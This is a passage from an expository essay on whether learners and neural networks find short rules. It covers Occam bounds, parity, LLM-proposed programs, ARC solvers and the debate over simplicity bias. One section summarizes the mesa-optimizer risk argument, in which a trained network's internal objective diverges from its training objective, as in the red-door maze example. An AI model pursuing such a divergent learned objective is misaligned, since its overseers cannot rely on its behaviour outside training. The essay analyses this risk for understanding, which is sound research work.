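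In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton draws a general conclusion from histories like that of chess. He argues that researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a subject into programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that use growing computing power eventually work better. Search and learning, he writes, are the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and he recommends building in only the means to discover knowledge.

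Sutton wants the part of a system that people write to have a short description. He doesn't claim that the finished system will have one, and he regards the contents of minds as irredeemably complex. Stockfish's development fits his account, since its programmers replaced a hand-written evaluation with a trained one that takes far more bits to describe.

One fair objection is that general methods are hard to separate from human knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that convolutional networks, one of Sutton's success stories, succeeded partly because people built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive search, but its designers also gave it an evaluation function with about 8,000 features. Sutton's examples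 also span decades in which computing became much cheaper. On a fixed budget, an idea such as alpha-beta pruning can help as much as 14 doublings of computing power, and people found it by thinking about the structure of games.

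## Can a learner find a short rule when one exists?

A learner often has only examples to work from. It might be given bit strings labelled 0 or 1 and have to label new ones. If the rule behind the labels is short, a few hundred examples usually contain enough information to identify it or a close approximation, but the computation can be difficult. Trying every short program takes far too long, training a network by gradient descent can fail to find rules that fit in a line of code, and some short rules are probably impossible for any efficient method to find. A pretrained language model can find many short rules from 200 examples, largely because it has already learned from pretraining what kinds of rules people write.

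### Why a short rule needs few examples

Suppose that a rule takes $L$ symbols to write in an alphabet $\Sigma$ of $|\Sigma|$ symbols. There are at most $|\Sigma|^L$ rules of that length. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. A bad rule labels $m$ independent examples correctly with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The probability that any bad rule fits all the examples is therefore at most $|\Sigma|^L e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This falls to $\delta$ or below once

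$$m \ge \frac{L \ln|\Sigma| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With that many examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any rule of length $L$ that fits them all has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. This is the Occam bound, named after the principle of preferring simple explanations.

A learner usually doesn't know $L$ in advance. It can try rules in order of length and divide the permitted risk $\delta$ among the lengths, with smaller shares for longer rules. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, give the resulting bound on the error of the first rule that fits ("ERM" means choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the examples):

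$$\text{error} \le \frac{L \ln|\Sigma| + \ln(2L^2/\delta)}{m}$$

For a rule of 20 symbols from an alphabet of ten, an error rate of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, this requires about 560 examples. Knowing the rule's length in advance would reduce that number by only about 70. But there are $10^{20}$ candidate rules of that length, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 3,200 years to try them all. Ten more symbols would add about 240 examples and multiply the number of candidates by ten billion.

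If switching programming languages makes the rule 300 bits longer, the number of candidates grows by a factor of $10^{90}$, but the learner needs only about 2,100 more examples.

The bound assumes that some rule of this length fits the examples, and that the examples come from the same source as the later cases. It holds for any short rule that fits, even one that didn't produce the labels. It gives no such assurance about a long rule that fits, which matters for neural networks.

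### A rule hidden in ten positions

Parity is the standard test case. Someone secretly picks ten positions in a string of 100 bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of those ten bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick the positions, so naming the right set takes about 44 bits.

Two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all strings, so each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 49 examples, the probability that only the right set remains is at least 95 per cent. Checking all 17 trillion sets at a billion per second would take almost five hours, and a rule with 20 hidden positions would take much longer.

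A learner that recognises the problem as a parity can avoid this search. Each example gives an equation modulo 2, with one unknown per position that equals 1 if the position belongs to the secret set. With 110 random examples, the equations determine all 100 unknowns about 99.9 per cent of the time, and Gaussian elimination solves them in roughly a million steps. This takes about twice as many examples as the exhaustive search, but a tiny fraction of the time. So there is a short, fast method for learning parities when the labels contain no errors.

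### What gradient descent can detect

Gradient descent starts from a network's initial weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the error on a batch of examples, rather than setting up equations. When the batch is large, this direction is an average over many examples.

The computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced a model of learning in which the learner sees only averages, never individual examples. In each statistical query, the learner specifies a function of the input and the label and receives the function's average over all cases, accurate to within some tolerance.

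Averages contain almost no information about a hidden parity. For example, if the label of a three-bit string is the parity of its first two bits, the first bit alone matches the label half the time, and so does the parity of the first and third bits. Only the parity of the first two bits does better than chance. With ten hidden positions, a guess that has nine right does no better than one that has none right, so a learner has no small improvements to guide it. Silva's program with blanks had the same property.

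Singhal and colleagues use this to derive a lower limit for a simplified form of training. Their learner changes one weight at a time, uses each example once, and rounds each example's contribution to the gradient to $b$ bits. If $N$ is the number of possible secret sets, the number of examples it needs to reach an error rate of 25 per cent reliably is at least proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{2^b}$$

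For ten positions out of 100, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 4 million, but the precision factor $2^b$ reduces the limit. If we ignore the unspecified constant, training needs at least 2 million examples with one-bit gradients, about 16,000 with eight-bit gradients, and about 63 with 16-bit gradients. At 22 bits or more, the limit is less than one example. Real training commonly uses 16 or 32 bits and changes all the weights at once, so this theorem doesn't explain why ordinary networks fail on parity.

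A different limit comes from Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. They add random noise of size $\sigma$ to the gradients and compute each gradient from a batch of $m$ examples. For parities, their result amounts to

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{N}\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $J$ is the total size of the gradient steps when the same network trains on random labels. If $J/\sigma$ is 100 (an invented figure), accuracy on the ten-position task is at most 55 per cent, even with batches of unlimited size. With batches of one example, the right-hand side exceeds one, so the bound no longer limits accuracy.

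Abbe and Sandon prove that this gap exists. With one example per step, gradient descent can emulate any efficient learning algorithm, including elimination for parities, even with moderate noise. The update from a single example can record that example in the weights, whereas a noisy average over many examples loses it. But the network has to start from weights constructed to make it carry out the learning algorithm. These weights don't depend on the secret rule.

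Batches of one are not essential if the arithmetic is exact enough. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, show that with fine enough precision, gradient descent is as powerful as any method that learns from samples, whatever the batch size. An average over many examples still depends slightly on the secret set, and enough digits make that dependence readable. Abbe and Sandon had already noted in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from gradients, so any proof of failure needs further assumptions. The results differ mainly in those assumptions:

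| Result | Gradients | Starting weights | Can it learn a hidden parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Rounded to $b$ bits, one weight at a time | Any | Only with at least about $\sqrt{N}/2^b$ examples |
| Abbe and Sandon, large batches | Noisy averages | Any | Not efficiently, if the number of secret positions grows with the string |
| Abbe and Sandon, single examples | Moderate noise | Specially constructed | Yes |
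| Abbe, Kamath and colleagues | Very precise, any batch size | Specially constructed | Yes |

The positive results therefore show that gradient descent can run a good learning method if someone has already built one into the network. Ordinary training starts from random weights, and Abbe and Sandon conjecture that such training fails, even without added noise, on functions that a random network can't predict at all.

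Experiments on the ten-position task are consistent with this. Singhal and colleagues trained a network of 75 million weights from scratch on 100,000 examples. It fitted nearly all of them but got only 50.7 per cent of new cases right, close to chance. A Python program of about 100 characters computes the rule, and by the Occam bound, any program that short which fitted the same examples would be right at least 99.5 per cent of the time. The bound gives no useful guarantee for the network, because its weights take more than a billion bits to write out at 16 bits each. Training tends to favour simple functions among those that fit, but evidently this kind of simplicity is different from having a short Python program.

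### Rules that may be out of reach for every method

Gradient descent is one way to look for short programs, but Soviet researchers suspected in the 1960s that no method could do much better than trying every program. This suspicion became known as the perebor conjecture, from the Russian word for brute-force search. Mazor and Pass (2024) describe this history in *Search-to-Decision Reductions for Kolmogorov Complexity*.

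One version of the question concerns Kolmogorov complexity with a time limit. Given a string of $n$ bits, the task is to find the shortest program that prints it within $t$ steps, where $t$ is polynomial in $n$. The time limit removes the halting problem, as it did for Legg's predictors, and lets us check whether a proposed program prints the string by running it for $t$ steps. The conjecture is that finding the shortest program takes close to $2^n$ steps in the worst case. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved either.

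Mazor and Pass note that a variant of the conjecture, which allows a specially designed circuit for each string length, is false because circuits of size about $2^{4n/5}$ are enough. For 100-bit strings, that is about a million times smaller than $2^{100}$. No single program is known to achieve a similar saving for all lengths. The circuits can contain information that took a long time to work out, much as Korf's tables did.

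Mazor and Pass also show how much it would help to know whether a short program exists. Suppose a learner could find out immediately whether a string has a program of about $s$ bits that runs in about $t$ steps. It could then recover a program piece by piece. It would attach possible first bits of the program to the string, check whether the longer string still has a short description, keep the candidates that pass, and continue with the next bit. If too many wrong candidates passed, it would pick one of them at random and start again from there. Mazor and Pass prove that a method of this kind takes about $2^{\epsilon s}$ steps for any chosen $\epsilon > 0$, apart from a polynomial factor, although the program it finds may be slightly longer and slower than the best one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a 100-bit program, the exponential part falls from $2^{100}$ to about 1,000. So if the perebor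 conjecture is true, much of the difficulty of finding a short program lies in telling whether one exists.

The conjecture is about the worst case, and a learner can make good predictions without finding a short program. Cryptography gives a stronger reason for pessimism. A pseudorandom function is a short program that uses a secret key to assign a label to every input. If the function is secure, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its labels from coin tosses. A learner that predicted new labels noticeably better than chance could do so, which means that no efficient learner can predict them that well, whatever form its answer takes.

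With a 128-bit key, about 920 examples would be enough for a learner that could try all $2^{128}$ keys to reach an error rate of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The examples contain enough information, but no feasible computation can extract it. Learners that rely on noisy averages fail on parity, but Gaussian elimination solves it quickly. By contrast, no efficient learner can learn a secure pseudorandom function, and anyone can produce a new one by choosing a key at random. So, assuming that standard cryptography is secure, a capable agent will not always find a short rule when one exists.

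### Asking a language model for candidates

Most rules that people want to learn were not designed to be hidden. A learner might do well if it tried plausible programs first. Singhal and colleagues use a pretrained language model for this purpose, in a method they call LLM-PV, for "propose and verify":

1. Split 200 labelled examples into two halves.
2. Show the model the first half and ask for a concise Python function that computes the labels.
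3. Repeat this up to five times, and discard duplicates and programs that fail to run.
4. Test the remaining programs on the second half and keep the one with the fewest errors.

The model gets no feedback from the second half and its weights don't change, so its success depends on the probability $p$ that it proposes a good program. It needs roughly $1/p$ proposals, as in Levin tree search, and five are enough 95 per cent of the time if $p$ is about 0.45. Typing 100 characters at random would produce a particular program with a probability of about $10^{-211}$.

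Testing candidates on a held-back half of the data makes it safe to use a model whose proposals are unreliable. If one of five candidates labels all 100 held-back examples correctly, its error rate is below about 4.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however the model produced it. The Occam bound for Python programs of this length gives no guarantee at this sample size.

Singhal and colleagues tested the method on 13 tasks, with 10,000 new cases for each. They compared it with other methods, including three language-model networks of 1 to 2 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on the same 200 examples. The table gives percentage accuracy for some of the tasks at an input length of 100, where guessing scores about 50. "Tools" means the model, GPT-5, could write and run code before proposing a program.

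| Task | Best network trained from scratch | LLM-PV, no tools | LLM-PV with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 52.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity of ten secret positions | 51.3 | 50.4 | 100 |
| Is the string a palindrome? | 51.6 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Are two kinds of brackets balanced? | 51.5 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Cellular automaton parity | 50.2 | 50.2 | 100 |
| Is the number prime? | 58.8 | 52.9 | 100 |
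| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 56.0 | 64.0 | 80.6 |
| Does the graph have many separate parts? | 54.7 | 51.0 | 96.9 |
| Parity of the SHA-256 hash | 51.0 | 50.2 | 50.1 |

With tools, GPT-5 scored 100 per cent on ten of the 13 tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on eight, but stayed close to chance on the cellular automaton. Given only ten-bit strings as examples, LLM-PV found rules for pattern matching and for a three-position parity that also worked on 100-bit strings, where the trained networks fell to chance.

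Asking for a program was essential. When GPT-5 had the same examples and tools but had to label new strings directly, it scored 79 per cent on the ten-position parity and 51 per cent on a pattern-matching task that LLM-PV solved perfectly. Two automated research agents built on GPT-5 stayed near chance on most tasks because they searched for the best standard machine-learning model, none of which can easily express the rule.

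The search can involve far more than five programs, because a model with tools can write many programs, run them on the training half and reject them before making each proposal. The model also draws on an enormous amount of knowledge. The size of GPT-5 isn't public, but one of the open models in the comparison has 33 billion weights, or about 530 billion bits at 16 bits each, and without tools it recovered only one of the 13 rules. The procedure here is therefore very long even though its result is perhaps 100 characters, whereas AlphaZero's short procedure produced a long result.

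Singhal and colleagues tested LLM-PV on five ordinary tables of data, such as census records for predicting income, after rescaling and shifting the numbers so that the model wouldn't recognise the data. LLM-PV did about as well as standard methods, so its large advantage in the other tests seems to depend on there being an exact, short rule to find. Singhal and colleagues expect the method to get worse as rules become longer or less like the programs the model has seen.

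### Was the rule discovered or recalled?

The model clearly recalled some of the methods rather than inventing them. In a log of its reasoning on the primality task, GPT-5 starts with the last digit and digit sums, moves on to remainders after division by small numbers, and ends with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm from the 1970s. It still had to infer from 100 labelled numbers that the property was primality.

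Solving the ten-position parity took both prior knowledge and information from the examples. The model had already learned what a parity is and how to solve equations modulo 2, and the log shows it doing so. But the experimenters picked the ten secret positions at random from 100, so the 44 bits needed to identify them had to come from the examples. With only ten examples in total, LLM-PV scored 49.3 per cent, which is unsurprising since ten labels contain at most ten bits. The score rose from 50.4 to 100 per cent with tools, which also suggests that recalling the method isn't enough and that something has to carry out the elimination.

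The cellular automaton task is better evidence of discovery. Each bit of a string changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours, and the label is the parity of the new string. In the log, the model tries simple parities and then linear rules, both of which fail. It then searches through combinations of features, such as the end bits and the number of places where a 0 precedes a 1, until one fits all the examples. A little algebra confirms that a shorter rule of this kind exists. The label is 1 exactly when the number of places where a 0 precedes a 1, plus the last bit, is odd. A learner can find this rule without knowing how the automaton works.

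Singhal and colleagues also take the model's score of 80.6 per cent on the "plus 47" task as a sign that it often discovers structure it hasn't memorised. This is less convincing, since the exact rule would score 100 per cent. A program that only checked whether any prime up to 31 divides the shifted number would score about 81 per cent, even if the last digit were no help. The model's scores ranged from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent across five differently worded prompts.

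The failure on SHA-256 has a different cause from the failure on a secret key. SHA-256 is a public hash function that scrambles its input. It is in Python's standard library, so a program for this task needs only a line or two, and a model that guessed it could confirm the guess immediately. But the labels look random, so the examples give no reason to try this function over any other. The method finds short rules when the model assigns them a high probability beforehand, or when partial tests on the examples lead towards them.

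### Small networks on ARC puzzles

A learner doesn't always need a large store of knowledge. ARC, a collection of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, tests whether a solver can infer a new rule from a few examples. In each puzzle, the solver sees several pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and must produce the missing grid in another pair.

CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu presented in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), trains a new network of about 76,000 weights from scratch on each puzzle alone. It uses gradient descent to minimise an estimate of the number of bits needed to describe the puzzle's grids, and the completed description supplies the missing grid. It solved 20 per cent of the puzzles in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, taking roughly 20 minutes for each. So gradient descent can find some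 short rules when description length is part of what it minimises. The network's design helped considerably, because it has built-in operations for directions on the grid and treats colours as interchangeable.

The Tiny Recursive Model, from Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), has about 7 million weights. It applies the same two-layer network repeatedly to improve a draft answer, so a small description specifies a lot of computation. It scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Unlike CompressARC, it trains on many puzzles at once, including altered copies of the example pairs from the puzzles it is later tested on.

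Large commercial models now score far higher on ARC-AGI-1 than the small networks do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verifies the large models' scores on a different set of puzzles, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the different puzzles can't explain such a large gap. The small networks show that a system can infer some new rules with very little stored knowledge, though the highest scores still come from systems that store vastly more.

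## Does training favour short, general procedures in neural networks?

Training favours simple functions among those that fit the data, and experiments on small networks have measured this bias. Some AI safety researchers conclude that training on varied tasks will tend to produce a general search procedure, because a search procedure takes less space to specify than all the behaviour it generates. This conclusion is much less certain than the bias itself, because the kinds of simplicity that training favours can differ from program length, and searching uses computation that a network could use in other ways.

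### A search as a compressed policy

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs, plans or strategies that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's weights. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. If gradient descent produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer.

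One argument for expecting training to produce networks that search is that some tasks require very complicated behaviour, and training tends to select simpler algorithms. A network that searches compresses this behaviour by storing only a way of finding it, just as minimax replaces a table of tic-tac-toe moves. It can also identify the important features of its surroundings while it runs, so its weights don't have to contain them.

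Hubinger and colleagues worry about this outcome because the network's objective may differ from the one its programmers trained it on. They imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to search for red objects instead, and its behaviour would look perfect until it met a blue door.

### How much of parameter space a procedure fills

Extending this argument in 2022, John Wentworth argued that varied tasks reward generality because one routine that handles many tasks takes less room than many narrow ones. Planning also breaks down into smaller planning problems. For example, a routine that accepts any start and any goal can plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle through Sacramento by calling itself for each leg. To keep such a routine efficient, the network could learn heuristics that suit its environment, or generate them by problem relaxation.

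Wentworth expects training to favour compact procedures because they use few of a network's weights, leaving the others free to take any value. More settings of the weights therefore carry out a compact procedure than one that uses many weights, so training is more likely to end at a setting that carries out the compact one.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and each weight a procedure uses must lie within a particular tenth of its range. A search procedure that uses 300 weights then fills $10^{-300}$ of the space of possible settings, and a bag of heuristics that uses 400 weights fills $10^{-400}$. If training picked at random among the settings that fit the data, it would produce the search procedure $10^{100}$ times as often as that particular bag.

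But if more than $10^{100}$ different bags of this size fit the training data, together they take up more space than the search procedure. There could be that many, since 100 extra weights with ten distinguishable settings each have $10^{100}$ combinations. More varied training data would eliminate more of the bags, which is another reason to expect general procedures mainly from varied tasks.

The calculation also rests on three assumptions:

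- The search procedure really does use fewer weights. In an ordinary feed-forward network, data pass through each layer once and there are no loops. A step that a program writes once and repeats five times may need five sets of weights.
- The unused weights have no effect. A weight that feeds into a working part of the network usually does have one, so some weights may have to take particular values just to keep the idle parts out of the way.
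- Training ends at a procedure with a probability roughly proportional to the space the procedure fills. Gradient descent starts at one point and moves in small steps, so it could miss a large region that is hard to reach.

### A fixed budget of computation

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) objects that the compression argument relies on human programmers' idea of simplicity. Programmers look for short programs because their time costs far more than computer time. With no limit on computation, the shortest program for a task is usually some form of explicit search, and bogosort is an extreme case.

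In deep learning, the problem is instead to find the weights that give the best approximate answer within fixed limits on computation and memory. In Vendrov's illustration, a network is limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation used for search is unavailable for running a better policy directly.

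By his figures, the network can perform five billion operations in total. If evaluating one candidate plan takes ten steps of ten million operations each (an invented figure), the network can evaluate at most 50 candidates. In chess, with about 35 legal moves per position, that is enough to examine every move once. Examining every reply as well would require 1,225 evaluations. Such a network might do better to use all its operations to recognise good moves.

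Vendrov thinks that gradient descent selects for short programs far too weakly, if at all, to make up for this disadvantage. He expects training to produce something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics, though he says nobody really knows what kind of program it selects in realistic settings.

Vendrov allows for exceptions. An agent trained in randomly generated mazes has few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so search is at little or no disadvantage. A bias towards simplicity could then decide which of the two training produces. Evolution is another exception, because a genome has limited room for instructions. Vendrov adds that future training methods might impose a similar limit, for example if many computers trained one network over slow connections.

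The budget in Vendrov's illustration applies to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning makes one pass for each word or part of a word. With 50 steps per pass, 10,000 passes give it 500,000 steps in sequence for one answer. Because every pass uses the same weights, the model can also repeat a procedure without storing it again. Vendrov's objection is therefore weaker for these models than for a network that must answer in one pass, although the benefit of a longer computation still has to justify the extra computation.

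### What counts as search

Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov uses it for a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best one. The more candidates a process evaluates, the more search-like it is. A* is a central example, and a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off, is a central counterexample.

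Wentworth means any process that can take any goal from a wide class and return a plan for it. Listing possible actions and evaluating each one is only the crudest way to do this. His shopper with the full calendar, for example, never compares complete plans.

Vendrov replies that this definition covers methods such as Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations directly. Another commenter objects that it seems to cover lookup tables too. Wentworth answers that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems.

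Suppose a trained network could plan for almost any goal while considering only a dozen options. Wentworth would count this as the general-purpose search he predicted. Vendrov would call it "not very search-like", and his argument about computation barely applies to it. He explicitly allows that training might produce goal-directed behaviour or internal representations of outcomes.

There is also a substantive disagreement about what gradient descent selects for. One commenter defends the volume argument, arguing that behaviours with shorter descriptions fill more of parameter space. Vendrov instead thinks that large networks generalise because gradient descent finds functions with a small norm, a measure of size.

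His counterexample is a model consisting of a single square matrix of weights. Each setting of the weights gives a different function, so no function fills more of the weight space than any other, and a random matrix generally has no description shorter than itself. The volume argument therefore works only where many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour and the behaviours with the most settings have short programs.

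### Four kinds of simplicity

The participants in this debate use "simple" for at least four different quantities:

| Measure | What it counts | How it can differ from program length |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | Bits in the shortest program for the behaviour | |
| Parameter volume | Share of weight settings that produce the behaviour | Depends on the network's design |
| Weight norm | Sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) or squares (L2) | A small weight can contain many digits |
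| Learning coefficient | How fast the volume shrinks as the permitted error falls | Error-tolerant parts count for less |

A weight of 0.02234 takes more bits to describe than a weight of 0.1, because its simplest exact fraction is 1117/50,000 rather than 1/10. But the L2 penalty on it is about 20 times smaller, because the penalty is proportional to the square of the weight. In principle, a network could store an entire text in the digits of one small weight.

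The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights do the same thing. The settings whose error is within a small amount $\epsilon$ of the minimum occupy a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ falls, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient.

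Suppose a model has one weight $w$, whose best value is zero. If the error is $w^2$, keeping it below 0.0001 requires $w$ to stay within 0.01 of zero. If the error is $w^4$, $w$ only has to stay within 0.1 of zero, a range ten times as wide. The learning coefficient is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. The weight affects the error in both cases, so counting the weights in use would give both the same score.

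Daniel Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus Short*, applies this to programs. He considers a machine that sometimes misreads a symbol of its own code. A symbol raises the program's complexity by up to 1/2 if a single misreading can change the output, and by less if the program can recover. Of two equally accurate programs of the same length, Bayesian learning therefore favours the one that corrects its errors.

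A longer program could be simpler than a shorter one. If each fragile symbol adds 1/2 to a program's complexity and each error-tolerant one adds 1/4, as in the one-weight example, and these contributions can be summed, then a program of 150 error-tolerant symbols has a complexity of 37.5, while one of 100 fragile symbols has a complexity of 50. Running a program several times and taking a majority vote is one way to make it error-tolerant, but this also makes it slower.

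Murfet's result is about Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all settings of the weights and updates it as data arrive. Researchers don't fully understand how closely gradient descent resembles this, and nobody knows whether ordinary training favours error correction. Murfet warns against assuming a fundamental link between the simplicity bias of networks and description length until someone proves one. He also speculates that an agent that effectively controls its environment might correct errors in this way and so need a simpler policy. That would connect simplicity with goal-directed behaviour without relying on short programs.

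### Measuring the bias of a network

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (preprint 2023, *Nature Communications* 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured how strongly a small network favours simple functions. The network had ten layers of 40 units and learned functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, which gives $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, functions.

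They set the network's weights at random 100 million times, without training, and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which detects repeated patterns in the list of outputs. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones, and the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity.

This alone doesn't show that the bias helps networks generalise, so Mingard and colleagues also varied its strength. In networks with tanh units, drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the bias. They compared initial weights with standard deviations of 1 and 8. They trained each network on 64 of the inputs until it made no errors, tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set.

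On simple target functions, the strongly biased network made significantly fewer mistakes. Both networks did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random from all functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

The weakly biased network still produced the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as often as the average function. This wasn't enough because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function is half as likely as one that is one bit simpler, every level of complexity has the same total probability. If it is 60 per cent as likely, each level has 1.2 times the total probability of the level below, and a level 50 bits higher has about 9,000 times as much. Similarly, whether training produces a search procedure or a bag of heuristics depends on how much more likely the search procedure is than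 each bag of heuristics, and on how many such bags there are.

Mingard and colleagues also found that training reaches functions with roughly the same probabilities as sampling random weights and keeping those that fit the data. They cite an earlier comparison that found the same for many data sets and network designs. This is good evidence for the assumption that training reaches functions in proportion to the volume of weights that produce them, at least approximately.

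The experiment is weaker evidence for the rest of the compression argument, because it measures the complexity of a function's outputs and not of the procedure inside the network. A minimax player and a lookup table that make identical moves on every board would get the same score. A bias towards simple functions can favour rules that extend to new cases, but it doesn't determine how the network computes them. Simplicity by this measure is also different from having a short program, as Singhal and colleagues' trained network showed when it failed on the ten-position parity.

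### Putting description length into the objective

Another way to get short procedures is to ask for them directly. The minimum description length principle, MDL for short, selects the model $H$ that minimises

$$|H| + |D:H|$$

where $|H|$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and $|D:H|$ is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. Storing the data inside the model lowers the second term but raises the first. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied a version of this idea to neural networks in 1993.

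Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, used minimum description length to teach networks simple artificial languages. In one language, every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. They wrote each weight as a fraction and counted the bits for every unit, connection and weight. Rounding a weight to a simpler fraction changes this count in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it. They instead used a genetic algorithm, which made random changes to 125,000 networks over 25,000 generations and kept those with the lowest total description lengths.

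The method found a network using 500 training strings with at most 22 a's, and this network was always right on the next 1,000 lengths. It was small enough for Lan and colleagues to prove that it works for every length. They also trained standard networks in 84 configurations. The best of them scored 99.8 per cent on the a's and b's, but 79 per cent on adding binary numbers, where the MDL network scored 100 per cent.

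The method could also fail when data were scarce. On a language whose strings consist of equal runs of four different letters, the MDL network scored 68.6 per cent after 100 training strings, while the best standard network scored 99.8. After 500 strings, the MDL network scored 99.9.

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) took or built a perfect network for each of six languages, then continued the search from that network with different penalties on complexity. With a suitable objective, the search should keep the perfect network or replace it with one at least as good.

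The table shows results from a genetic search that could change both the weights and the design of the network. Each figure is the percentage by which the final network's error on test strings exceeded the lowest possible value:

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty, size capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
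| Two kinds of matching brackets | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Small fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

MDL often also shortened the networks. A hand-built network for nested sums shrank from 967 bits to 431 with no loss of accuracy. When the search could change only the weights, all the methods stayed within 0.2 per cent of the optimum on the two simplest languages. In that setting, the gap on the two kinds of brackets was zero for MDL, 2.8 per cent for L1 and 11.2 per cent for L2.

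The 2.0 per cent gap for the brackets shows that the shortest description isn't always the correct rule. The MDL search replaced a perfect 579-bit network with an approximate 327-bit one, which added only about nine bits to the description of the training data. If those extra bits grow in proportion to the data, the perfect network would give the shorter total description with about 29 times as many training strings. Lan and colleagues used 20,000 strings for the same language.

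Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent starting from perfect networks for three of the languages, with L1, L2 or no penalty. Performance got worse every time. For one kind of matching brackets, the gap grew from 0.8 to 5.0 per cent with L1 and 4.4 with L2, but only to 1.0 without a penalty. The description of the weights grew from 148 bits to around 5,000. Much of that growth may come from very small changes to the weights, because even a tiny step turns a weight of exactly 2 into a number with many digits. Abudy and colleagues tried only one strength of penalty, and a weaker one might have done less damage.

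These results support Vendrov's claim that ordinary training doesn't minimise program length. They don't refute the volume argument, which doesn't require a penalty on the weights. The direct approach currently takes a lot of computation. Each genetic search ran on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours to find networks with at most a few dozen units.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

Zach Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, suggests that deep learning works because it searches tractably for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a solution built from small parts, each of which handles only a few inputs.

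Furman thinks the best direct evidence is that researchers have found such structures inside trained networks. He also cites a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which the same image network learned both real labels and random ones. It generalised well from the real labels but not at all from the random ones. Furman thinks this is because training can find a short program that fits the real labels, whereas the network has to memorise the random ones.

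One commenter points out that all networks of the same design have the same number of weights, so their descriptions are equally long. Furman answers that the weights specify an "effective program", which may be much smaller than the network. For example, a unit that never activates can be left out of it. Two networks can also compute the same function by different effective programs and respond differently to further training. The idea is useful because measures based only on outputs miss this difference, but nobody has a precise definition of an effective program. Furman notes that gradually changing a network's weights can turn one program into another, with no obvious point at which the switch occurs.

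He also leaves open how gradient descent could find good programs so efficiently. Gradient descent can't find all of them. For example, a large network can represent a secure pseudorandom function, which a Bayesian learner with unlimited time could find but gradient descent could not. The match between training and random sampling that Mingard and colleagues report therefore can't hold for every task.

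Furman tentatively suggests that simpler programs may lie on the path to more complex ones, so that training builds a solution in stages. If so, training is likely to produce a short procedure only when its parts are useful before the whole is complete. A commenter recalls an experiment in which networks had to compute the parity of the answers to several easy questions about images. Training stalled at about four questions, but reached about 20 when the network also received the answer to each question separately.

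Furman's hypothesis, even if correct, is weaker than Wentworth's prediction. A network that recognises dogs by combining detectors for eyes, fur and snouts has learned a program in Furman's sense, but it doesn't take goals as input or make plans.

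## What procedures have been found inside trained networks?

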